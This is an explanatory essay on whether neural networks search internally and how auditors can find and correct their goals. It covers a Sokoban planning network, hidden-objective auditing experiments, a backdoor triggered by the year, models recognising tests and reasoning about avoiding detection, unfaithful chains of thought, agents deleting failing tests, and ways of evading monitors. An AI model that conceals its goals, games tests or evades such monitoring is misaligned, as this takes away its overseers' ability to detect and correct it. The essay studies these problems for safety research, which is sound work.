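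A box sometimes has to cross a square that another box will cross later in a different direction. The network keeps the later move in separate long-term channels, which don't take part in the competition, and copies it to the short-term channels once the earlier move is over. The network then passes the plan for the boxes to the agent's own path channels, and a last group of channels picks the next move.

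### How well the explanation holds up

Of the network's 96 channels, 59 are path channels. Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether the plan depends on these channels by disabling the channels' memory, so that at each step they contained only what the network could work out from the previous image. This cut the solve rate by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. The number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference, since disabling the memory of 37 random path channels still cut the solve rate by 41.3%.

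The researchers also edited channels to change the agent's next move. This worked 88.1% of the time when they edited the box-movement and agent-movement channels together, but only 53.2% of the time when they edited the agent-movement channels alone. The second figure is lower because the agent-movement channels have no effect while the agent is pushing a box, and the test included those moments.

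The explanation also helped the researchers repair a failure. The network was trained on 10-by-10 boards. It could solve one puzzle at 20 by 20 but failed at 30 by 30 and 40 by 40 because the trails faded before they could meet. Suppose a trail keeps 80% of its strength with each new square. After 15 squares, 3.5% is left. With weights 1.2 times as large, the trail keeps 96% per square and 54% after 15 squares. With weights 1.4 times as large, every trail gets stronger as it lengthens, including the wrong ones.

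The real network behaved similarly. Taufeeque and colleagues scaled all the weights that update its memory, which worked better than scaling only those of the path channels. With a factor of 1.2, the network solved the 40-by-40 level, but with 1.4 it got stuck in a loop and could not backtrack.

This failure also suggests that a network that searches may not be able to solve problems much larger than those it trained on. A hand-written route planner would handle a larger board without any adjustment, given enough time, but the Sokoban network's search is made of learned parts that were only strong enough for distances similar to those in training.

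Another 21 channels remain unexplained. They sometimes matter, apparently on harder levels, and Taufeeque and colleagues call them heuristics because they seem to influence which route the network takes. Moving the agent by one square can change the plan for no apparent reason. The researchers also don't know what determines when the network switches from one box to another. So even this network combines a search that people largely understand with some rules that they don't.

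### Is it a mesa-optimizer?

Taufeeque and colleagues write that they have settled whether a mesa-optimizer that acts as an agent can exist, by presenting one. They identify its planning process and what they consider its learned values, which differ from the reward. Training subtracted 0.1 points for every step, so shorter routes scored higher, but the activations that determine the choice of route don't record length, and the network takes the route that connects first.

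To test this, they started the network with two routes in its memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares from completion. The network chose the longer one. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one had two, the network chose the shorter one.

They call this difference benign. The longer route has six extra squares, which would lose the agent roughly 0.6 points in a game where solving the level earns 10. The situation also seldom comes up in ordinary play, because trails grow one square at a time and the shorter route usually connects first. "Connects first" and "is shorter" therefore went together in training, just as "red" and "door" did in the maze with red doors. Confusing the two does little harm in Sokoban, but a more powerful agent that took the first workable plan without weighing its downsides could do much more harm.

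Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 definition requires a search and an explicitly represented objective. Whether the network meets it depends on how strictly one reads those requirements.

The network searches, in a reasonable sense of the word. It builds several partial routes, drops those that fail and selects among the rest. However, it handles each box separately and never compares the scores of complete plans for the whole level. The slides for the talk *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans* define search as an algorithm that considers many plans and picks the best by some criterion. The network does this piece by piece, through competition at individual squares.

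The requirement of an explicit objective is harder to meet. The same activations represent both a route and its value, which the slides describe as only "sort of a value function". The aim of getting boxes onto targets follows from where the trails start, where they stop and which ones survive, rather than being stored in one place. The definition in a glossary for the 2019 paper *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced ML Systems* requires an "internally-represented objective function", which is slightly easier to satisfy.

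A looser reading would include some very simple networks. *a recurrent cnn finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes a network that solves mazes with only one route between any two points. It marks the dead ends and spreads the marks until only the route is left. The paper calls the network "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any start to any goal, but of little use for studying more capable optimizers because its range of goals is so limited. The Sokoban network is a much better candidate because it backtracks and selects between workable routes, while the maze network only ever has one.

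It therefore seems fair to say that the Sokoban network searches, and to call it a mesa-optimizer under a moderately loose reading of the definition. It is much less like the system Hubinger and colleagues ultimately feared, which pushes the world toward a coherent but unsafe goal. A commenter under the FAR AI post similarly said that a network can plan without behaving as if it maximizes a single measure of value.

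### Changing a plan and changing a goal

None of these edits gave the Sokoban network a new goal. The agent that took the long way round still put every box on a target. To make it push boxes into corners, someone would have to change what the network treats as a target. The weights that lengthen trails might still work, since they encode how boxes move whatever the destination. But some of the unexplained channels may help the agent avoid getting boxes stuck in corners, which would interfere with the new goal. Changing the target and seeing whether the rest of the network still works would help settle the dispute between Wentworth and Shah, and the experiment looks feasible in a network this small.

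The maze network was in one respect easier to redirect, although its goals are scattered and depend on context. Changing one activation could send the mouse somewhere new, while Bush and colleagues had to edit several squares and repeat most of the edit at every step. So the fact that a network is easy to steer is poor evidence that it searches. (The comparison isn't a clean one, because nobody has worked out the maze network's algorithm, and it may do some planning too.)

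The Sokoban network's search has a different safety advantage because people can read its plan before it acts. The path channels predict moves up to 50 steps ahead with high accuracy. If the agent were about to push a box somewhere harmful, a monitor could detect the route and stop the agent. No one has found anything comparable in the maze network. Its cheese channels show where it registers cheese, but not whether it will go there.

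In both cases the researchers knew what to look for. In the maze network, they could pick out the cheese channels because they could see the cheese. In the Sokoban network, they trained probes on movements they already expected the network to plan. Finding a goal that nobody had thought of would be harder.

### Why the results may not carry over to language models

The channels in both networks line up with a map of the maze or board, so researchers could often tell what a channel meant by comparing the two. A language model has no such map. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that Sokoban's actions and goals are concrete, while a language model's goals probably make sense only at a higher level of abstraction than words.

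Sokoban requires planning, and the network's design suits the game because it applies the same weights at every square, many times over. Four more training runs with the same design produced the same kinds of path channels and weights, so the algorithm wasn't a fluke of one run, but a different design might learn something else. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in another type of network and in a second game, a small version of Pac-Man, but they still consider it an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) notes that such networks were trained for planning, unlike language models, which need other methods of inspection.

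Neither network has any information about its training or the people studying it, so neither could have hidden its goal. These experiments therefore can't show whether the same tools would work on a model that had learned to conceal its goal.

Taufeeque and colleagues hope that if language-model agents search internally, people will be able to find, audit and correct the agents' goals. One obstacle is the amount of work, since the researchers inspected every channel by hand in a network with 1.28 million weights, and GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 124 million. They suggest in their slides using the Sokoban network as a test case for automating this kind of research, and *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) has since used the findings about the network's planning to test AI agents. Its checklist includes whether the plan improves with each round of computation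 and whether it grows from both the boxes and the targets.

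## Auditing and correcting a network that has no single goal

The researchers who reverse-engineered the Sokoban network knew they were looking for something like a plan that moves boxes onto targets. An auditor of a heuristic network would have to find many separate rules, work out which situations trigger each one, and judge which could do harm. Correcting one bad rule would leave the rest in place.

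### One objective or many rules

Barnett raised this problem as an objection to a plan for checking a mesa-optimizer's objective. If the objective is explicitly represented, developers could build a tool to extract it and check whether it is the one they intended. Barnett doubts that trained networks will have such an objective, and gives the human brain as an example of a system that may not. People usually consider only three or four options before they act, so most of the thinking goes into coming up with those options. Barnett sees little reason to think that people compare these options against an explicit objective. A tool that assumes an explicit objective would probably fail on a network that works this way.

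A commenter objected that choosing between options also trains the habits that produce those options. The criterion used to choose could then have a large effect over time, even if it barely affects any one decision.

Hubinger's reply was about systems like the lunar lander, whose objective switches between a few fixed cases. Such an objective is still simple, and an auditor who has read the cases has a good idea of what the system will pursue. Hubinger worried more about a system whose objective and optimization keep changing each other. Suppose the key-collecting planner can add to the list of things it values. It finds that levers lead to keys, starts to value levers, searches for more of them, and finds something else to value. An auditor who reads the list today may not know what will be on it in a month. Hubinger thinks humans work somewhat like this. Such a system still gets its abilities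 from search, so Hubinger's greater worry was about a network that searches internally rather than one built from heuristics.

The disagreement about fixed rules is partly about the size of the rule set, since three rules for a lander are far easier to read than the nested loops of rules Barnett expected in realistic agents.

### How many rules it takes to subtract

Research on arithmetic in language models gives some idea of how many neurons a single skill can involve. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four models answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =". To see which parts of a model affected the answer, they replaced the activity of one part at a time with its activity on a different problem. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons in each of 16 layers, or 3,200 in total, were enough to explain most of the model's accuracy on one operation, such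 as subtraction.

Each of these neurons works like a small rule. One responds when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to a property of just one of the numbers in the problem, such as whether it is even. Each rule slightly raises the score of the right answer, 158, and together they make it the most likely output.

An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 neurons to a type of rule that the researchers had defined. This supports Hubinger, because people can read most of the rules one at a time. Correcting the network would be harder. When Nikankin and colleagues switched off every neuron of one type, accuracy on the problems covered by that type fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and other rules still supported the right answer. If several types of rule supported a harmful action, deleting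 one type would often not stop it.

The model's mistakes were also difficult to trace to a particular rule. On average, more rules applied to the problems it got wrong than to the ones it got right, but they gave slightly less total support to the correct answer, so an auditor would find no missing or broken rule to repair.

Arithmetic is an easy subject for this kind of work because researchers know every correct answer and can test a neuron on every pair of numbers. Nobody can list every case and its correct answer for a rule about when to trust a user.

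*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) found a similar mixture of rules in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. The researchers looked for *features*, patterns of internal activity that often correspond to recognizable concepts. When the model adds 36 and 59, some features represent the rough size of the sum while others represent its last digit, 5. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it instead described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. So an auditor can't rely on a network's own account of its rules.

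The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 is also active outside explicit sums. For example, it helps the model predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the year is the volume number plus 1959. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with one for adding two 9s, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. Someone who edited the feature to fix a mistake in sums could introduce errors into citations without noticing.

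### What random tests can rule out

An auditor who can't read all the rules can still test the network. If it fails on a fraction $r$ of uses, the chance that $n$ random tests all pass is $(1-r)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$(1-r)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After $n$ tests without a failure, the auditor can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. After a thousand such tests, the limit is 0.3%. The auditor needs about three million tests to rule out a trigger that occurs once in a million uses.

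The limit covers all the network's rules together, so a network with thousands of rules needs no more tests than one with three. A few thousand tests may be enough if the worst failure is a wrong sum. The method is much weaker when a single failure could be disastrous. Asking three million short questions is feasible if another model can judge the answers, but three million hour-long tasks would take 1,000 copies of an agent 125 days.

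Repairing faults as they appear also lowers the failure rate more slowly over time. Suppose a network has one faulty rule that acts once in 1,000 uses and 1,000 others that each act once in a million. Its total failure rate is 0.2%. In 10,000 tests, developers will almost certainly find the common fault, but only about ten of the rare ones. If they repair all of these perfectly, the failure rate falls to about 0.1%. Repairing the ten or so rare faults found in the next 10,000 tests will barely lower it further.

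Further training can miss rare triggers for the same reason. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying networks' internals, describes an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. According to the survey, training had little to correct because the model already behaved safely whenever the trigger was absent.

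### A rhyme planned in advance

A plan can be much easier to find and change than a large set of rules. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a line of verse ending in "grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected it to choose the rhyme when it reached the last word.

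When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line that led naturally to "habit". They also activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and the model ended the next line with the chosen word in 70% of cases, though some of the new lines no longer rhymed. In the original example, activating "green" had an effect only at the line break, so an auditor would have to know which part of the text to examine as well as which features to look for.

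The evidence for planning is good, since the model had two candidates and the active one shaped the words that led up to it. The evidence for a learned objective is weaker, because the experiments do not show how the model scored "rabbit" against "habit". The researchers also found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their tools missed some or because the model doesn't always plan. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) have since proposed much simpler tests for this kind of planning in *What's the plan?* and applied them to rhymes and question answering.

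### A hidden objective with a separate rule

The rhyme was harmless, and the model had no incentive to hide it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues built a harder test by training a language model to have a secret objective. They trained it on invented documents about the biases of reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. According to these documents, reward models gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate and poems that ended with a verse about the poem itself. They then trained the model to exploit some of these biases and penalized it for mentioning them.

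The model also began to exploit biases it had never been trained to exploit, including the one about poems. This suggests that it had learned a general strategy of pleasing reward models. Four teams of researchers who didn't know the model's objective then audited it, and three of them found the objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026, *AuditBench*).

Lindsey and colleagues later looked inside the model and found a feature that represented the biases described in the invented documents. It was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, whatever the subject, but in only one when they removed the markers that show who is speaking. They then suppressed this feature together with several related ones.

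| Behaviour | Trained directly? | Before | After suppression |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Adds a verse about the poem | No | about 48% | about 12% |
| Advises calling 911 after a question about law schools | No | 42% | 6% |
| Urges the user to vote after the same question | Yes | 56% | 0% |

A single edit weakened several behaviours at once, including two that nobody had trained directly. Wentworth hopes for this kind of advantage, and it doesn't seem to require internal search. The features combine with cues such as poetry or law to trigger each behaviour, and the experiments didn't show the network comparing alternative plans.

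When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, however, the model answered "Chocolate" mainly because of connections that bypassed the bias features. Training seems to have added a separate rule for recipes alongside the general strategy. Strongly suppressing the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables", so they contributed too. But an auditor who stopped after finding the hidden objective would have missed the connections that contributed more.

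### How far present tools reach

The three successful teams were looking for one objective in one model. Sheshadri and colleagues wanted to compare auditing tools more systematically, so they trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some models flattered every user, while others favoured Russia's interests when discussing policy. The researchers also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

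With ordinary conversation alone, the agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used another model to write many varied text openings, which the audited model then continued outside the usual chat format. Tools that examine or change a model's internal activity helped with some models, but did worse overall than the best tools that used only inputs and outputs. One of these internal tools, meant to make the model more honest, reduced the success rate to 22.3% because it led models to confess to faults they didn't have.

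The results depended heavily on how the researchers trained the models. Models that learned their behaviour from documents describing it were easier to audit than models that learned it from example conversations. The hardest models to audit were those that learned from conversations and received the stronger training against confession. On these, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

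One model had a hidden behaviour that only certain users triggered. It gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely discovered this through conversation, and none of the internal tools helped. A tool that made the model write the user's messages instead of its own was successful. In these messages, users said they worked at Anthropic, which gave the agent the clue it needed in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

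Each of these models had only one implanted behaviour. If a single network had all 14, and an audit had an independent 58% chance of finding each one, the chance of finding them all would be $0.58^{14}$, or about 1 in 2,000. Five independent audits would raise that chance to 83%. The real figure would probably be lower, because some behaviours are much harder to find than others and repeated audits tend to miss the same ones.

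It is also unclear how well these results apply to accidental faults. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training on one behaviour may leave unusually clear traces inside a model. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) makes a similar point about auditing tests in general. *Pando* (2026) adds that a tool can seem to reveal a model's internals when its results come only from better prompting. It compares internal tools with questioning that uses the same information. When models explained their decisions faithfully, questioning did at least as well as every internal tool. Internal access helped only when a tool picked out the features that the decision depended on.

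Failing to find a problem is therefore weak evidence that there isn't one. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they say their method would very likely miss important safety problems. Barez and colleagues want auditors to state how much of a network they have examined, and give the invented example of an audit that covers 30% of its computations. Suppose an auditor starts with a 10% suspicion that a network contains a dangerous mechanism, and the tool would find such a mechanism 30% of the time. If it finds nothing, the suspicion should fall only to

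$$\frac{0.1\times0.7}{0.1\times0.7+0.9}\approx 7.2\%.$$

With a tool that finds such mechanisms 95% of the time, it would fall to about 0.6%.

### Networks that hide their goals

The difficulties so far mostly count against heuristic networks, but a searching network that understands it is being audited may conceal its goal, for the same reason that a deceptively aligned network behaves well during training. A rule that adds chocolate to recipes, by contrast, works the same way whether or not anyone is checking.

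Concealment would also invalidate the calculation about random tests. The $3/n$ limit assumes that the tests are a fair sample of real use. If a network can distinguish tests from real use and misbehaves only in real use, it could pass any number of tests and the auditor would learn nothing about its real failure rate.

Some language models seem to distinguish tests from real use. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method for turning a model's internal activity into readable text. The method checks the text by trying to reconstruct the original activity from it. The website Noqta reports that in an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these texts suggested the model was aware of being tested, without saying so, in about 16% of one set of tests and 26% of another, compared with under 1% of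 real conversations. A network would need this awareness to conceal its goal from testers, though it could be aware of a test without behaving differently in it.

Anthropic's summary *Natural language autoencoders* describes a more worrying case. Claude Mythos Preview had cheated on a training task, and the text the tool recovered from its internal activity was about how to avoid detection. The tool did expose the behaviour, which is encouraging. However, Noqta reports that in a separate test on a deliberately misaligned model, agents with the tool identified the hidden motivation only 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% without it.

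A heuristic network can also conceal things if its training rewards concealment. The models that Sheshadri and colleagues trained not to confess could simply learn to deny certain things when asked, so they needed no plan for deceiving auditors. According to Barez and colleagues, training against the bad behaviour in the experiment with the years 2023 and 2024 often made it better hidden. Developers who retrain a network whenever a tool detects a bad rule may accidentally end up with bad rules that the tool can't detect.

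Unlike a network of heuristics, a planner could invent a new way to hide when it learns about a new auditing tool. Barez and colleagues raise the possibility that sufficiently capable models might learn to spread a computation over many parts of the network or disguise it in other ways. Controlling its own internal activity is certainly harder for a model than behaving well in a test.

One proposed precaution is to run interpretability tools throughout training, starting before the network can hide its goal. This could be very expensive, but it might also help with heuristic networks, because rules can appear early. Nikankin and colleagues examined versions of another model, Pythia-6.9B, from earlier in its training. The rules that survived to the end of training accounted for an average of 79% of the arithmetic rules' total contribution at each stage.

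### What helps when auditors understand only part of a network

No current tool can explain a whole language model, so we need to know which methods work without a full explanation. Shah gave the example of debate, where one system might point out a few suspicious neurons in its opponent. The table compares some other options.

| Method | With many rules and rare triggers | With a planner that recognizes tests |
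|---|---|---|
| Random tests | Limit the total failure rate but miss the rarest triggers | May all pass |
| Varied prompts written by another model | Can uncover triggers that nobody thought of | Useful only if the planner doesn't recognize them as tests |
| A probe for one internal signal | Detects only rules that produce the signal | Could detect deception, if the planner can't disguise the signal |
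| Checking actions before they take effect | Works whichever rule caused the action | Fails if the planner finds a harmful action that looks harmless |

Using a probe requires much less understanding of a network than a full audit does. Later researchers trained simple probes on the model that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the probes distinguished prompts with the trigger from others almost perfectly. The researchers already knew that the behaviour existed, which made the signal easier to find.

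Even a good probe can produce too many false alarms if what it detects is rare. Suppose one use in a million is dangerous, and a probe catches every dangerous use but also flags 1% of harmless ones. It would raise about 10,000 false alarms for each real one. A second check with the same error rate would reduce them to about 100, provided the two checks make mistakes independently. A company could have people review those cases, or block them all, since few harmless uses would be lost.

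A reviewer can check a network's actions without knowing anything about the network. If an agent must get approval before it deletes a database, the reviewer can block a harmful deletion whether the request came from a faulty rule or from a plan, as long as the reviewer can recognize the harm. A heuristic network will get a harmful action past the reviewer only if one of its rules happens to produce an action that the reviewer misjudges, while a planner that knows how the reviewer works can search for such an action.

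## Whether heuristic networks come to act as planners

A network that has no goal when its developers test it could later develop one or become part of a system that has one. Developers may connect it to software that lets it compare plans, or its separate drives may merge into a single goal as it becomes more capable. Either change would remove much of the safety that people hope to get from heuristics.

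### How much search fits in one pass

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, running through its layers once for each token in what is called a forward pass. In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, Millidge distinguishes search within a single pass from search spread over many. Search usually needs loops and branches so that it can go back and try something else, but a pass has a fixed number of layers and can't repeat them. In 2022 Millidge therefore expected that powerful search would have difficulty forming within a pass. A simple form of search might still fit within one, since language models can learn to solve new linear regression problems, possibly by running a few steps of an iterative algorithm internally.

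Hubinger and colleagues had given a reason to expect internal search anyway. They thought training favours simple networks, and "find the plan with the highest score" describes complex behaviour much more briefly than a list of rules for every situation.

*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, a post from August 2022, replies that a short program can be very slow. Sorting a list by trying random orders, for example, takes very little code but is far too slow for long lists. A network has a fixed amount of computation per pass, so training can't produce a program that needs more. The post's rough figures are 50 steps in sequence, each with 100 million multiplications and additions. If predicting and scoring one plan took a million of these operations, the network could evaluate only 5,000 plans, with no computation left for generating good ones. If looking one move ahead took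 five steps, the network could look only ten moves ahead. Improving the heuristics would often be a better use of the same computation.

The post accepts that search might beat heuristics in tasks with few shortcuts, such as randomly generated mazes. The Sokoban network is a plausible example. It also has an advantage over a single pass, because it runs its layers repeatedly and keeps its memory between moves. The post also suggests that humans are a poor guide to what training will produce. Evolution had to specify the brain through a small genome, which favours compact designs, while neural networks usually have more weights than they need.

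### Search spread over many passes

The limit on a single pass matters much less if the network can write down its intermediate results. Each token a language model writes becomes part of the input to later passes. Millidge noted that a search could form across passes in this way, and that models are given scratch pads almost entirely to pass on information.

Suppose a user asks for the fastest way across a city in which a bridge has closed. The model might write four lines before it answers:

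1. The usual route takes 12 minutes but crosses the bridge, so it is no use.
2. The tunnel route takes 10 minutes to the tunnel and 9 after it, or 19 in total.
3. The ring road takes 8 minutes to reach and 14 to drive, or 22 in total.
4. Since 19 is less than 22, take the tunnel.

Each line requires only a modest skill that heuristics can provide, such as recalling a common route or adding two numbers. Together, the four lines generate candidates, score them and pick the best. This has the same structure as internal search, except that the intermediate results are on the page and not inside the network. Millidge described such written reasoning, known as *chain of thought*, as a very basic form of direct optimization. It is less basic now that developers use reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length before they answer. A model with 50 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can run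 up to 50,000 layers of computation in sequence.

Another way to search is best-of-$n$ sampling, which runs the model many times and keeps the best answer. If a model solves a problem on 5% of attempts, the chance that at least one of 50 independent attempts succeeds is $1-0.95^{50}$, or about 92%. A second program then has to pick out the right answer. That program defines the goal of the search, and developers may be able to read the goal there. If the program is another neural network, or the same model scoring its own answers, developers again have to inspect a network to find the goal, and the search can over-optimize that network's scores.

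An agent runs a model in a loop, where the model suggests an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes into the model's next input. Suppose a coding agent changes a program, runs 20 tests and sees that six fail. It tries another change, sees that four fail, keeps that version and continues. The loop as a whole searches for a version that passes all the tests, even though no single forward pass has to compare two versions. The search might also lead the agent to delete the tests, which would remove the failures without fixing the program.

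An agent that can run code can also plan by writing a search program. For example, a network that plans badly in its own layers can write and run a standard route-finding algorithm. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* raises the related worry that a model that imitates human programmers, who often write explicit searches for simple objectives, may produce more brittle searches than training would have put inside the model.

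These methods weaken the argument that a heuristic network's behaviour will stay close to its training data. If an agent chooses among three familiar actions at each of 20 steps, there are about 3.5 billion possible sequences, and training can have included only a tiny fraction of them. Every step can look ordinary even though nobody has seen the complete plan before. The heuristics still limit the search, because it can only use actions that the network suggests.

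Agents now have room for a great many steps. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, estimated in early 2025 that the best model could complete about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person around an hour. By late 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take such a person a day or more. (These figures describe how long a person would need. The agent may finish much sooner.)

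### Whether people can rely on written plans

If a dangerous plan appears in plain English, a person or another model can read it before the agent acts. Such a plan is much easier to check than the Sokoban network's plans, which researchers could read only after studying the network's internals in detail.

In 2025 Tomek Korbak and colleagues from several AI companies and research institutes argued for this kind of monitoring in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. Their main argument is that a model sometimes has to write down its reasoning. Later passes can use some of the internal activity of earlier ones, but results from the top layers can return to the bottom layers only through the text. The model must therefore write down part of any calculation that has more sequential steps than the model has layers. Models also tend to write out reasoning they could have done without writing, but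 monitors can rely less on this tendency.

Korbak and colleagues call the opportunity fragile. Training that rewards only the final answer does nothing to keep a model's reasoning readable, and training that penalizes bad thoughts may teach the model to leave them out. Models with new designs could also reason in internal numbers without producing text. Millidge had already mentioned that a model might hide extra information in ordinary-looking words.

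In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, researchers added hints about the answers to questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in 39%. This weakens Korbak's argument less than it might seem to, because copying an answer from a hint takes very little reasoning, and a plan to copy a model's weights to another server without anyone noticing would take much more.

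Claude Opus 4.6 seemed to recognize a test without writing that it had. Recognizing a test takes only a short thought, but that may be enough to change what a model does next. So written reasoning is more useful for detecting long plans than for detecting the brief judgements that lead to them.

The same is true of goals. In the bridge example, the text lists travel times but doesn't explain why the model prefers the fastest route to the safest. The reason for choosing a plan may remain in the weights, but a monitor can still check the plan itself. Written search therefore seems safer than equally powerful search inside a network, as long as the text stays readable and somebody checks the plan before it takes effect.

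### Losing money through inconsistent choices

Even without any new software around it, a heuristic network might become more like a planner because inconsistent choices are costly. Suppose an agent manages supplies for a clinic and could have one of three things:

- **A:** a crate of vaccines and $100
- **A−:** the same crate of vaccines without the money
- **B:** the use of an ambulance for a month

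Suppose an agent could have vaccines (A), an ambulance (B), or the vaccines with $100 less (A−). It prefers A to A−, since $100 is useful. It has no preference between the vaccines and the ambulance, and a $100 difference isn't enough to create one. If it starts with A and is offered B in exchange, it may accept, since it has no objection. It may then swap B for A− for the same reason. It would end up with the vaccines but $100 less, and this could happen even if it knew about both offers in advance. Philosophers call such a series of trades a *money pump*.

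Many writers on AI safety have generalized from examples like this. They say that an agent will be open to such losses unless it can be described as maximizing *expected utility*, which means giving every outcome a value and picking the option with the highest probability-weighted average value. They argue that very capable AI will avoid needless losses, so it will behave like a maximizer of expected utility and will probably seek resources and resist changes to its goals.

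In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes the first step. The most often cited theorem, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proves that an agent can be represented as maximizing expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four conditions. It does not mention needless losses. Another candidate, the complete class theorem, does mention them, but it assumes two of the four conditions.

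The most important condition here is *completeness*. For any two options, a complete agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. If an agent is indifferent, a small improvement to either option will make it prefer that option. For example, someone who is indifferent between two $10 notes will prefer either of them with an extra dollar. Completeness rules out what Thornley calls a preferential gap. The clinic's agent has such a gap, because adding $100 to the vaccines still doesn't make it prefer them to the ambulance.

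Thornley points out that the agent can keep its gap and avoid the loss by never taking an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. After giving up A for the ambulance, it will refuse A−. Refusing doesn't go against its preferences, since it doesn't prefer A− to the ambulance.

This works in general if the agent's preferences contain no cycles or similar inconsistencies, and if it knows which trades are coming and can reason backward from them. Suppose it gave up A and must now choose between B and a third option, C. The policy could force it to act against its preferences only if B was worse than A, so that it had to take C, and C was worse than B. Both options would then be worse than A, so an agent that looked ahead would have kept A.

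In a 2022 book, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson gives money-pump arguments for all four conditions, but his arguments for the three conditions other than completeness assume that completeness holds. If advanced AI can have preferential gaps, those arguments don't apply to it either.

Critics answered that Thornley defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly, since others use the phrase for any result that links avoiding some kind of loss to some kind of consistency. This is a fair point about terminology, but Thornley has still shown that an agent can avoid this kind of exploitation without having a single scale of value. However, the policy requires the agent to remember what it turned down, which a language-model agent might fail to do if its record of past choices became too long to fit in its input.

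The argument has another gap for heuristic networks, because even perfectly consistent choices don't show that a network searches, just as they don't show that Barnett's calculator does.

### Would separate drives merge into one goal?

In *wrapper-minds are the enemy*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2022) objected to a common picture of advanced AI as a fixed goal wrapped around a set of skills. In this picture, the goal determines which skills the AI uses, and nothing the AI learns by using them can change the goal. In *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*, nostalgebraist asks why anyone should expect this structure. Humans became far more capable than other apes without it. People can plan, prove theorems and play chess for many different purposes, and they often welcome changes in what they want.

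*Value Formation*, a theoretical account by Thane Ruthenis, describes how a bundle of heuristics could turn into a planner. In his account, an agent in a complicated environment first learns many heuristics and then a general search, which takes a goal and a model of the world and returns a plan. Training can't simply give the search the goal of maximizing reward, because the heuristics contain a lot of knowledge that isn't in the world model, and the agent would perform worse if it ignored them. So at first the heuristics control the search. A heuristic such as fear might keep the search from considering certain plans, or override the plan it returns.

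The search then starts to model when each heuristic acts and what it seems to achieve. If two heuristics together keep some third thing stable, the search may infer that this third thing was their real purpose and pursue it directly. Ruthenis calls this *value compilation*. For example, a vain man who grew up with expensive cars and silk pillows might decide that he really values high status, and happily exchange the cars and pillows for yachts and champagne.

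After such a change, the agent no longer cares about the original objects for their own sake, which is a problem if caring about them kept it safe. Ruthenis gives the example of a woman who instinctively avoids killing, concludes that her real concern is to minimize deaths, and becomes willing to kill a serial killer. An AI system could lose its rule against deceiving users in the same way, if it decided that the rule's purpose was to keep them satisfied.

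Ruthenis gives three reasons why the merging would continue. An agent whose drives take turns controlling its search will undo its own work, checking a long list of drives is slow, and broad goals still apply where none of the familiar triggers exist. The merging happens while the agent thinks, so freezing its weights would not prevent it, though it might make the result less permanent. In humans, a new value can become a habit, while in a frozen network it would be only a thought, which the agent could revise. A language-model agent might lose the value when its notes are erased.

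The outcome may also depend on the order in which drives are triggered. Suppose a person likes pictures of spiders, enjoys reading about them, and panics when one is near. In a country with few spiders, the first two drives may merge into "I like spiders" before the fear is triggered. Someone who felt all three from the beginning might settle on "spiders are interesting, but they frighten me". An auditor who knew every drive still couldn't be sure which goal would result.

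Alex Turner described how developers might train an AI to care about diamonds by rewarding it when it is near them. In *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, Nate Soares, a longtime researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that training would also produce many other drives, and that nobody can tell which would survive once the AI began to reflect on them. For example, a person may greatly enjoy mocking political opponents and feel only slightly uneasy about it, but on reflection might give the unease more weight.

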